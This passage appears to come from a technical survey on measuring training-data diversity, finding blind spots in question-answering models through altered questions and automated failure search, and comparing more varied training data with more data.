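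Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, applied neuron coverage to language models, counting only the words and word pairs that matter most to the model's predictions. They used it to prune sentiment classification tests from CheckList, a template-based testing tool. For example, "I liked the cabin crew" and "I liked this aircraft" activated the same bins, so they dropped the second test because it added no coverage. On average, this pruning removed over 60% of the tests.

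That is good evidence that many template-based tests do nearly the same thing inside the model. It is less clear that neuron coverage identifies the best tests to keep. The paper reports that the share of tests the model failed rose by 13.8 percentage points for BERT and 7.3 for RoBERTa, but these figures take the best of ten coverage thresholds for each kind of test. Averaged over the thresholds, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa. A random subset would have had about the same failure rate as the full set, so the tests kept weren't much better than random ones at finding failures.

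Sekhon and colleagues got about the same accuracy when they used neuron coverage to select extra training examples as when they used random ones. Accuracy on sentiment classification was 90.41% with the coverage-selected examples and 90.45% with random ones. For judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 91.03% and 90.96%, respectively.

### Do the measures detect the right differences?

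One way to check a diversity measure is to build datasets whose diversity is known and see whether the measure ranks them correctly. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 measures this way on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. It separately varies the number of topics, how evenly the sentences are spread across them, and how different the topics are from one another. The first two are the richness and evenness that Nguyen and Ploeger borrowed from ecology.

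Average distance did well on simulated data, but on real text its rank correlation with the true order fell to about half. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and summarises its structure, was the best measure overall, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. No measure responded to only one component, so a researcher can't tell from a higher score whether a dataset gained new topics or just became more balanced.

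The choice of embedding also matters. Average distance detected the number of topics and their balance poorly with one embedding model but reasonably well with another. When Su and colleagues switched to embeddings designed to capture writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in topic.

Diversity of reasoning is harder to measure than diversity of topic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions to a maths problem used the same approach. Measures based on word pairs and on embeddings often disagreed with these judgements. Small rewordings, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches. This is partly because correct solutions share so much setup. In the median problem,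 61% of the words overlapped.

The researchers then used a language model to sort many more solutions by approach, after checking that it agreed with people 85% of the time. The usual measures could generally tell a set of solutions with one approach from a set with several, but they were much less reliable when both sets had several approaches and one had an extra one. This seriously limits their use for improving a dataset that is already fairly varied. Optimising such a measure can even reduce the number of approaches. When Lee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with a reward for varied wording, the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to 1.5.

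These were model-generated solutions rather than training examples, but the same problem arises with training questions. "How long did the old kettle last?" and "What was the lifespan of the previous kettle?" share only the words "the" and "kettle" but need the same reasoning.

### Do the measures predict results after training?

A measure that describes diversity imperfectly could still be useful if models trained on high-scoring datasets do better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 53 datasets and Qwen2.5 7B on 25, each with 10,000 examples, and had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to general requests. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models on subsets of synthetic data, controlling for size and quality. They tested the models out-of-distribution on maths and on inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

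The table gives each measure's correlation with performance. The figures from Jung and colleagues are rank correlations, while those from Yang and colleagues are averages of a rank correlation and a linear one.

| Measure | Yang, Llama | Yang, Qwen | Jung, maths | Jung, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of different words to all words | −0.27 | −0.30 | | |
| Entropy of word pairs | | | 0.74 | 0.66 |
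| Average embedding distance | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Vendi Score on embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 | | |
| Entropy over reasoning skills | | | 0.81 | |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 | | |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | | |
| G-Vendi | | | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Facility location measures coverage. It is high when every example in a reference pool has a close neighbour in the selected set. Yang and colleagues used the data they selected from as the pool, rather than a sample of the test requests, which may be one reason the measure predicted almost nothing for Qwen.

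NovelSum and G-Vendi look much better than the rest, but the team that designed each one also tested it. NovelSum adds up how far each example is from the others, giving the nearest ones the most weight and stretching distances in crowded regions. Yang and colleagues designed it after studying where older measures went wrong on the same Llama datasets. Its correlation drops from 0.97 to 0.55 without the extra weight for near neighbours, and to 0.81 if that weighting is too steep. The correlation of 0.90 on Qwen is more convincing, though it comes from only 25 datasets. Some of the datasets in both groups came from different sources, so their quality may have differed along with their diversity.

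G-Vendi replaces embeddings with gradients. For each example, it uses a small language model to compute the direction in which training on that example would move the model's weights. If two examples push the weights the same way, they probably teach much the same thing, even if their wording differs. G-Vendi measures the dataset's diversity as the Vendi Score of these directions.

Jung and colleagues compared diversity of reasoning with diversity of topic and phrasing. They generated 100,000 maths problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people), and another 100,000 from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first collection had more kinds of reasoning, and the second had more topics and phrasings. A model trained on 10,000 problems from the first collection scored 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 38.2 for a model trained on the same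 number from the second. The embedding-based Vendi Score was nevertheless higher for the second collection (24.5, against 22.0 for the first). G-Vendi matched the order of the test results, with 63.2 for the first collection and 51.9 for the second.

Which part of an example one measures also matters. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, fine-tuned models on fixed-size selections from 117,000 requests, after one model had rewritten all the responses to even out their quality. Performance correlated positively with the variety of words in the responses and negatively with the variety of words in the requests. Of the standard measures applied to requests, self-BLEU had the strongest correlation with performance, at only 0.42. For responses, length correlated more strongly with performance (0.73) than entropy did (0.58). But length didn't fully explain the benefit of varied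 responses, which still helped when the researchers kept them all to about 500 tokens.

None of these studies trained models specifically for question answering, and only Jung and colleagues tested for distribution shift. Their results are fairly good evidence that the right kind of diversity predicts robustness on reasoning tasks. They don't show that G-Vendi would rank SQuAD-like datasets correctly, since a question-answering model can fail on a product review because of its language even when the reasoning is trivial.

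### Choosing a measure for a given shift

If a sample of questions from the new setting is available, it is best to measure coverage first, because it can show which examples to collect. Diversity measures are more useful when nobody knows what questions the model will receive, or when choosing between datasets with similar coverage.

The measure should match the expected shift. If the source of the text will change, as from Wikipedia to product reviews, it makes sense to measure the passages instead of the questions, using embeddings that capture style as well as topic. If people will word their questions differently, self-BLEU is reasonable if computed separately within each kind of question, so that it compares the wording of questions that ask for the same sort of thing. If the questions will require new kinds of reasoning, wording and ordinary embeddings are poor guides, and labels for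 the reasoning or a gradient-based measure are likely to work better.

Entropy over answer types is easy to compute, but it may not help much in predicting robustness to a change of source, since answer types explained little of the performance drop that Miller and colleagues measured.

Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy as a general-purpose diversity score for embeddings, with the Vendi Score as their second choice, and advise against average distance. Graph Entropy grows with the number of examples, so the datasets being compared must be the same size. Diversity is also worth measuring again after any quality filtering, since Wu warns that aggressive filters can remove rare language and specialist knowledge along with the errors.

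Because the correlations vary so much between models and tasks, anyone planning to build a large dataset around one of these scores should first test that score on a small scale. The test is to train the intended model on a few equal-sized sets with different scores and check whether the higher-scoring sets give better out-of-distribution accuracy.

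## Generating altered questions to find blind spots

A *blind spot* is a kind of question on which a model fails systematically without its usual test set revealing the failure. Measuring coverage shows which kinds of question the training set lacks, but a model may do well on some of those and fail on others that the training set contains. One way to find blind spots is to slightly alter questions the model already answers correctly and see which alterations make it fail.

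### An audit step by step

1. Take a question that the model answers correctly.
2. Alter one thing, such as a name, a comparison, the wording or a date in the passage. If two things change at once, it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure.
3. Work out the right answer to the altered question without looking at the model's answer. Ideally two people do this separately and drop the question if they disagree.
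4. Ask the model the altered question.
5. Sort the failures into kinds by what went wrong, not just by topic. Then write a few fresh questions of each kind. If the model gets most of them right, the first failure was probably a one-off.

The model got some of the questions in step 1 right by luck, so it would probably do a little worse on any new questions, altered or not. A fair way to measure the drop is to choose a random sample of test questions, regardless of how the model answered them, and compare its scores before and after they are altered.

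A model is *oversensitive* if its answer changes when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. It is *undersensitive* if its answer stays the same after an edit that should change it, as replacing "first" with "last" usually should. Sen and Saffari's model could often answer from the first word of a question alone, so it was probably undersensitive to much of the rest. An audit needs both kinds of alteration, because a model that gave the same answer to every question about a passage would pass any test made up only of rewordings.

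Here is an invented review: "My old kettle lasted nine years. This one leaked after two months, and the shop took three weeks to refund me." The table gives one original question, four altered ones and an imaginary model's answers.

| Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the old kettle last? (original) | nine years | nine years |
| What was the old kettle's lifespan? | nine years | nine years |
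| how long did teh old ketle last | nine years | three weeks |
| How long did the new kettle last? | two months | two months |
| How long did the old toaster last? | no answer | nine years |

The model is oversensitive to the typing errors and undersensitive to the change from kettle to toaster. Its accuracy on the five questions is 60%, but it fails the group as a whole. *Consistency* counts whole groups:

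consistency = groups answered correctly throughout / all groups

Suppose the shop writes 50 such groups and the model gets all five questions right in 20 of them. Its consistency is 20/50 = 40%, while its accuracy on the 250 questions could be from 40% to 88%, depending on how many it got right in the other 30 groups. Consistency also falls as groups get larger. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get both questions right in 81% of pairs, but all five right in only 59% of groups of five. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between groups of similar size.

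### Contrast sets written by experts

A *contrast set* is a test set of small, meaningful alterations to existing test examples. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets, five of which test reading comprehension. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, altered the examples by hand. Most of the alterations changed the right answer. The researchers worked without a model in the loop so that the tests wouldn't target one model's quirks. For most datasets, each alteration took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand.

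The table shows how some of the best models of 2020 did on the reading-comprehension sets. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for BoolQ.

| Dataset | What it requires | Altered questions per group | Original test | Altered questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, arithmetic, ordering | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Tracking who or what a word refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
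| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes or no | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

On ROPES, the model was only slightly more likely to answer an altered question correctly when it had answered the original correctly. If it did as well on these originals as on the whole test set, its accuracy on altered questions was about 37% in those cases (17.6/47.7), compared with 32.5% overall. On BoolQ, the errors were more concentrated. If they had fallen at random across groups of average size, consistency would have been about 17%, not 59%. The model seems to have got most groups entirely right and failed repeatedly in the others, as it would if it had blind spots.

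In DROP, questions about which of two events came first usually followed the order of events in the passage, so a model could do well without reading the dates. The results suggest that the model used this shortcut. It scored 47.3 F1 when Gardner and colleagues changed the order of the events in the question or passage, or swapped their dates, compared with 67.5 on questions to which they added a reasoning step.

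The altered questions may also have been somewhat harder. People's scores fell by 3.0 points on ROPES, compared with the model's 15.2, but on Quoref they fell by 6.8, nearly half of the model's 15.1. A model that scores well on a contrast set may still have blind spots that show up only on alterations nobody wrote. Safety testing has the same limitation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and its results can depend heavily on who is searching, for how many rounds and with what tools.

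### Searching automatically

Language models can write and check altered questions far faster than experts can. The difficulty is deciding which questions to alter, because random alterations waste most of the budget on things the model can do, while a search that only pursues known failures keeps finding the same ones. ProbeLLM, a system that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe, balances the two with hierarchical Monte Carlo tree search, a method adapted from game-playing programs:

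1. Ask the tested model questions from an existing test until it has got several wrong. Each failure becomes a starting point in two search trees.
2. Choose a tree. The *Macro* tree produces questions on topics unlike those already tried, and the *Micro* tree produces small variations on one question, for instance by swapping a name.
3. Move down the chosen tree to a promising question.
4. Have a language model write a new question from it, with a reference answer that the model works out or checks using web search and Python code.
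5. Ask the tested model the new question, have a language model judge the answer against the reference, and update the counts of tries and failures along the path.

At each branch, the search picks the question with the highest score:

score = failures / tries + *β* × √(ln(parent's tries) / tries)

The first term favours questions whose variations have often caused failures, and the second favours those with few tries so far. Suppose a parent has had 20 tries and *β* is 0.5. A question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The search explores the second question, although its failure rate is lower, because two tries are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

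To group the failures, ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe each error, then computes an embedding of the question and the description together. This helps separate different mistakes on the same topic. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of failures and leaves out isolated ones. A language model describes each group based on its most typical failures and those at its edge. ProbeLLM pairs the edge failures with similar questions that the tested model got right, which helps the language model describe where the weakness stops.

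Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 generated questions for each of five starting tests, not all of which were question-answering tests (one was on programming). Llama 3.1 8B got between 71% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the starting test. Because ProbeLLM is designed to find failures, these rates don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The variety of failures it found is more useful. About 240 of the model's failures on existing tests formed 4 clusters, while a similar number from ProbeLLM formed 19. Some of the extra clusters may be new topics instead of new ways of failing, because the Macro search changes the topic and the embeddings still reflect it. Another 37% of the Llama failures that ProbeLLM found belonged to no cluster.

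Five people checked samples of the output. They rated about 94% of the reference answers correct, agreed with the automatic judge every time, and picked out a failure inserted from another cluster 93% of the time. Across model generations, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's five clusters was on a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

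Another approach is to train the model that writes the questions. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about images in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*. Their question-writer earns a reward when the tested model answers a valid question wrongly, and the reward is larger if the question differs from earlier successful ones. One of their comparisons suggests why the bonus for variety is needed. Fine-tuning the question-writer on known failures raised the share of valid questions that the tested model got wrong from 32% to 37%, but the questions' Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, fell from 56 to 44.

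### Generalising from individual errors

Someone who understands why a model made one mistake may be able to predict others. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) tested this on classifiers, which choose a label instead of writing an answer, in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*. They started with a classifier's high-confidence errors. For example, one film review criticised the "haphazard" use of stock footage, and the classifier made a confident error when that word was replaced with "thoughtless".

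A person or GPT-3.5 first described a possible cause of a classifier's error, in terms general enough to cover similar errors. The person or model then described a different cause that might produce errors nobody had seen yet, and wrote new labelled examples for both. To test whether these examples targeted real weaknesses, Lippmann and colleagues retrained the classifiers on them. Confident errors fell by 22% on average with GPT-3.5's examples and by 16% with people's, while accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-3.5's examples also cost less than a tenth as much.

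This evidence is only indirect, because a drop in the number of errors may not show which blind spots have gone. The tasks were sentiment, paraphrase and inference, and the classifiers were BERT and Llama 2. Question answering may be harder, because a wrong answer can take many more forms than a wrong label.

### Rewording questions for systems that search

Rewording a question can do extra damage in retrieval-based question answering, since it may change which passages the system finds. In *adaptive* retrieval, the model also decides whether to search. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested such systems on questions from six datasets, including SQuAD and HotpotQA. They used software to make six variants of each question: casual, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelt and ungrammatical.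 Twelve people also reworded 600 of the questions, producing two versions of each.

Turning questions into statements or commands had little effect on accuracy. Of the six alterations, spelling errors generally lowered it the most. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining several facts, they cut the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 63.4% to 50.6%. The human rewordings were sometimes just as damaging, but their effect varied greatly with the setup. On the same dataset, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.4% with a retriever that compares embeddings, but only from 61.0% to 57.1% in another comparison.

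When people reworded questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its decision on whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Randomness in the model's output doesn't fully explain this, because on SQuAD the decision changed about as often when the researchers turned that randomness off.

The human versions were shorter than the software's, and their wording was less predictable to the models. On questions that needed several searches, the later searches tended to drift off topic and miss the necessary evidence. An audit that uses only machine-made rewordings would therefore miss some of the problems that real users' questions cause. Even these human versions may be less challenging than real queries, because their writers were language-technology researchers who could see the original question and its answer.

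### Failures that aren't the model's fault

If the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer looks like a failure. This matters more for better models. About 6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers didn't pass the human check. Llama 3.1 8B got about 80% of its questions wrong, so bad reference answers could explain only a small part of its failures. GPT-5.2 got 29% wrong, so if the same 6% applies to its questions, bad reference answers could explain over a fifth of its apparent failures.

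The choice of question-writer raises a similar doubt. Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 as the question-writer with Llama 3.3 70B and, separately, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four tested models had higher average error rates on the Llama questions. GPT-5.2, for example, got 46% of the Llama questions wrong and 32% of the Claude questions. Llama may have written harder questions, but it may also have written more wrong reference answers.

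Judging without a reference answer is even less reliable. Jain and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each question about an image was valid and whether the tested model had answered it wrongly. People agreed with 80% of its judgments about validity and 75% of its judgments about the answers.

An alteration can also change the right answer by accident. One of the original questions that Jang and colleagues used asks which of two films "has the director born earlier". A human version begins "Who was born first", which seems to ask for a person. Their scoring looks for the reference answer in the output, so a model that gave only the right director's name would lose the point. (In this case the searches also went wrong, so the scoring wasn't the only problem.)

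Other altered questions keep their meaning but are unlike anything people would ask. One of the misspelt versions begins "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". Failing to answer that question is weak evidence of how a model will handle ordinary typing errors. The simplest check is to compare altered questions with a sample of real ones and have people answer both. Altered questions that people can't answer should be removed from the test.

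### Blind spots that the searcher shares

Automated searches can miss real failures as well as report false ones. If the model that writes the questions has learned the same falsehood as the tested model, it may give that falsehood as the reference answer, and the tested model's mistake will count as correct. ProbeLLM's use of web search and Python makes this less likely. But in its main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, described the errors and judged the answers, so the system is probably least reliable when testing GPT-5.2 or closely related models.

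*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents AuditDM, a system that trains a model to find images and questions on which the tested model disagrees with a group of other models. AuditDM treats the group's shared answer as correct instead of using reference answers. After training, 91% of 20,000 attempts exposed an error that stronger models and human checks confirmed, compared with 21% before training.

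AuditDM assumes that the tested model is rarely right when all the others are wrong. Liu and colleagues report evidence for this, but even if it is true, the method can't find errors that all the models make. The comparison models came from the same two families as the tested models, PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3. If all of these models misread clocks in the same way, AuditDM would get no reward for generating questions about clocks. Using question-writing models from different developers, and reference answers from documents or people, should reduce the overlap in blind spots.

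### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Comparing the results of two separate searches can give an estimate of how many kinds of failure both missed. This method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. Researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in the next catch have marks. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the method was used earlier to inspect software for faults.

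Take some invented numbers. One search finds 40 kinds of failure, a second finds 30, and 12 kinds are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40 kinds, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all kinds, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different kinds between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small counts:

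estimated total = (41 × 31 / 13) − 1 ≈ 97

With so few kinds on both lists, the estimate is rough. A standard 95% interval around it runs from about 65 to 129. (Good-Turing estimation answers a different question, namely how often the next failure will be of a new kind.)

The calculation assumes that finding a kind in one search doesn't change the other search's chance of finding it. Similar searches break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 kinds, and each search has a 60% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average each search finds 35 kinds, with 18.5 in common. The estimate is 35 × 35 / 18.5 ≈ 66, a third too low, because the lists overlap mainly on the easy kinds. The estimate also leaves out any kinds that neither search could find. But if one search tries only rewordings and the other only new topics, they will find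 few kinds in common and the estimate will be too high.

The estimate also depends on how the auditor decides that two failures are of the same kind. If three of the 12 matches go unnoticed because the searches described them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. If the auditor merges different kinds, the estimate falls. Theodoro studied matching while counting actions missing from software logs. In one simulated setting, his 95% intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when he matched them by what they described. Kinds of failure have no exact identifiers, so it is best to have one person sort all the failures from both searches together, without knowing which search each came from.

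As with Good-Turing estimation, the result depends on how finely failures are divided into kinds. The total may also keep growing as the search continues. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of recurring kinds grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If the number of kinds grew at exactly that rate, each doubling of the failures would add about the same number of new kinds. This is a postulate, and the paper notes that testing it would require counting the kinds found in samples of different sizes. An auditor can make the same count after 50, 100 and 200 failures and plot the results. If the curve is still rising steeply, the search has probably stopped too early.

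## Comparing more varied data with more data

Suppose a model trained on Wikipedia questions often fails on product reviews, news and forum posts. Its developers could collect more Wikipedia questions or collect questions from other sources. Adding sources usually adds examples too, so any improvement could come from the variety of the data or the amount. To separate the two effects, the developers need to compare training sets that differ in variety or size, but not both.

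### A grid of training sets

The simplest complete design uses four training sets:

| | 10,000 examples | 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | A | C |
| Five sources in equal shares | B | D |

The developers train the same model on each set and test it on a source that none of them includes. If the letters also stand for the resulting scores, then

effect of variety at 10,000 examples = B − A

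effect of quantity with one source = C − A

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

B − A is a *fixed-size comparison*, which varies diversity but not the number of examples. C − A varies the number of examples but keeps the source fixed. A negative interaction between variety and quantity means that they partly substitute for each other, while a positive one means that extra examples help more when they are varied. Comparing B with C shows whether a small varied set can replace a large uniform one, but doesn't isolate the effect of either variety or quantity.

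Adding data to a dataset always changes its diversity at least slightly. Another 30,000 Wikipedia questions will bring new topics, so C is more varied than A in topic, though not in source. It is also best to draw each set several times and train a model on each draw, since models trained on two random samples from the same source can easily score a point apart.

### What else has to stay the same

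Five other things tend to change along with variety:

| What may change | How it misleads | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target | One new source may happen to resemble the test | Test on several targets and report every single source as well as the mixture |
| Quality | New sources may contain more wrong answers | Check a sample from each source, or have one model rewrite all the answers |
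| Difficulty | New questions may be too easy or too hard to learn from | Match the sources by how often a reference model gets them right |
| Repetition | A small source may need duplicates to fill its share | Remove duplicates and limit reuse |
| Training steps | A larger set may get more updates to the model's weights | Compare at equal steps and at equal passes through the data |

When the datasets differ in size, the two models can't have both the same number of passes and the same number of training steps. With 50 examples per step, one pass takes 200 steps for 10,000 examples and 800 steps for 40,000. If both models make one pass, the model with more data gets four times as many updates. If both train for 800 steps, the model with 10,000 examples sees each one four times. Heavy repetition can seriously harm a model, as it did when Yang and colleagues filled sets of 10,000 with copies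 of 100 examples. A short run can also favour the uniform set, since *Facts in Stats* found that models with more diverse data started behind and overtook later.

### Five question-answering datasets at a fixed size

Talmor and Berant filled in three corners of this grid in 2019. They fine-tuned BERT on 75,000 examples from each of six sources separately, then on a mixture of 15,000 from each of five. (Two of the six sources are TriviaQA, once with Wikipedia pages and once with Google snippets. Only the Google version went into the mixture.)

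They tested the models on five datasets that none of them had trained on: CQ (real Google queries), CWQ (multi-step questions on web snippets), ComQA (questions from the WikiAnswers site), WikiHop and DROP. The table gives exact-match scores. The paper lists only the scores for each dataset, so the means here are simple averages computed from its two tables of scores on unseen datasets, one by training source and one by mixture size.

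| 75,000 training examples from | CQ | CWQ | ComQA | WikiHop | DROP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 23.6 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| NewsQA | 24.1 | 12.4 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| HotpotQA | 27.7 | 15.5 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | 30.3 | 16.5 | 23.6 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 17.6 |
| SearchQA | 30.3 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| TriviaQA (Google) | 35.4 | 19.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 18.7 |
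| Five-source mixture | 34.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 20.7 |

The mixture's advantage depends on the comparison. It averaged 20.7, which is 4.4 points above the expected score from picking one of the six sources at random (16.3) and 2.0 points above the best single source overall. But the best-matched source for each target beat the mixture on four of the five targets, all except ComQA. Always using that source would average 21.1, slightly more than the mixture.

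The mixture's advantage over TriviaQA with Google snippets comes mostly from WikiHop and DROP, the two targets where that source did badly. On CQ and CWQ, which also use web snippets, the mixture did slightly worse. This pattern looks more like better coverage than a general improvement in reading. For example, the mixture contains some HotpotQA, which was the best single source for DROP.

The mixture's advantage over the best single source also depended on the model. With DocQA, an older model without BERT's pre-training, the mixture averaged 17.8 and the best single source 17.9. Both were well above 13.7, the average across the six single sources. So the evidence that mixing beats picking a single dataset at random is stronger than the evidence that it beats the best dataset.

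Talmor and Berant also held the five sources fixed and varied the size:

| Examples in the mixture | Mean exact match |
|---|---|
| about 37,000 | 19.1 |
| 75,000 | 20.7 |
| 150,000 | 20.8 |
| 250,000 | 22.0 |
| 300,000 | 22.4 |
| 375,000 | 22.5 |

At about 37,000 examples, the mixture did roughly as well as the best single source with twice as many. Ten times as much data added 3.4 points, or 18%. The paper reports a 26% improvement, which is the average of the percentage gains on the five datasets. DROP raises that average most because its score rose by about 79%, from 6.3 to 11.3, while no other dataset gained more than 17%.

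The experiments don't include the fourth combination, a single source with several times as many examples. The results therefore can't show whether adding more data helps less when the data is uniform than when it is varied, or whether a model trained on 375,000 TriviaQA questions would have matched one trained on the mixture.

Both effects are much smaller than the effect of training on the target dataset itself. A model trained on the largest mixture scored 13.3 on WikiHop, while one that started from the 75,000-example mixture and then trained on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples scored 50.5. The starting point also mattered little after such fine-tuning. Across all the targets, models that started from the mixture were only 0.3% worse on average than those that started from the best single source.

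### Two results that mix variety with size

Each TriviaQA question comes with three kinds of text: Wikipedia pages, Bing snippets and Google snippets. Talmor and Berant trained a separate model on 75,000 examples of each kind and another model on all 225,000. The combined model scored 54.7 on the Wikipedia version, compared with 50.1 for the model trained on that version alone. It also scored higher than the single-source models on the Google version (67.7 compared with 60.7) and the Bing version (54.4 compared with 53.1).

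This result shows that extra passages for existing questions can be valuable, and finding passages is cheaper than writing questions. It doesn't show that varied passages are better than more passages of one kind, since the combined set was three times as large. A fixed-size version of the experiment would give each of the 75,000 questions one passage, chosen at random from the three kinds. The experiment also provides little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar text, because the combined model had trained on all three kinds of passage in the test.

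The other result is on adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage. A larger version of BERT trained on the 375,000-example mixture scored 66.7 exact match and 73.1 F1, compared with 60.4 and 66.3 for the same model trained on SQuAD alone. The gain is encouraging because none of the five sources was designed to teach models to ignore such sentences. But the model trained on the mixture saw over three times as many examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from variety. Comparing 75,000 mixed examples with 75,000 from SQuAD would have been a fairer test.

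### Agents that answer questions with tools

A more recent experiment, *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole grid. It studied agents, which are language models that can run tools such as web searches and database queries before answering. A model generated the training questions by first running real tools and then writing questions that the results could answer. In one question, the agent has to identify a diabetes drug from its medical classifications and then find the difference between its two tablet strengths.

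They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of a stronger model answering such questions. The most varied data used 373 tools, covering finance, medicine, biology and academic research, while the most uniform used only web search and page browsing. Each training run had 300 steps. The table shows averages of the paper's ten out-of-distribution scores, which come from nine tests. Without this fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averages 14.2.

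| Tools in the training data | 12,000 examples | 48,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing only | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Finance | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| Four specialist fields | 29.9 | 31.8 |

Training on four fields instead of finance alone adds 8.0 points with 12,000 examples and 4.8 points with 48,000. Increasing the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000 adds 5.1 points for finance alone and 1.9 points for four fields. The interaction is 4.8 − 8.0 = −3.2 points, so variety and quantity partly substitute for each other here. Training on 12,000 examples from four fields also gives better results than training on 48,000 from either single field.

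The size of that lead depends on the test. On MedAgentBench, which uses medical records, training on the 12,000 varied examples gave a score 17.9 points higher than training on 48,000 search-only examples. On a test of financial research, the lead was 13.3 points. On three tests of general web research and hard knowledge questions (BrowseComp, HLE and xbench), the leads were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.0 points. The search-only data trained the same skills that these three tests measure, so even a tie is a good result for the varied data.

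Some of the gains come from the training data's similarity to the target, since the training fields include medicine and finance. But similarity can't easily explain the gain on xbench, a web-research test, because the added tools were for specialist databases, not web search. The xbench score rose from 31.2 with finance data to 50.1 with data from four fields.

Search-only training with 48,000 examples also lowered scores relative to the untrained model, from 38.4 to 29.7 on MedAgentBench and from 10.8 to 4.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing software.

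The fixed number of training steps makes the effect of more data less clear. At 64 items per step, 300 steps cover 19,200 items, so the model would have seen less than half of the 48,000 examples unless each item contained several. A longer run might have shown more benefit from the extra data.

The *DIVE* results are relevant to retrieval-based question answering because the agents look things up and return short factual answers. *Beyond Quantity* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is less directly relevant because it trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to use software tools over several turns. The model averaged 41.5 on tool-use tests before this training and 49.0 after training on 500 varied examples. Training on 5,000 examples from any one of three rival datasets gave averages of 42.8 to 45.9.

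This is a large difference for a tenth of the data, but the datasets differed in much more than variety. The new examples came from a different generation method and involved more complex sequences of actions. Removing the step that selects tools for broad coverage, while keeping the size at 500, lowered the score on one of the tool-use tests from 36.7 to 34.7. This narrower comparison is probably a better guide to what variety contributed. Increasing the number of varied examples to 5,000 also helped, raising the average to 52.5.

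### Causal questions at 5,000 examples

A varied training set can even work better than a specialised one on the kind of question the specialised set covers. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated questions about cause and effect in mathematical symbols, computer code and ordinary language. They also varied the kind of reasoning required. Some questions asked how often two things occur together, some what would happen after an intervention, and some what would have happened if the past had been different.

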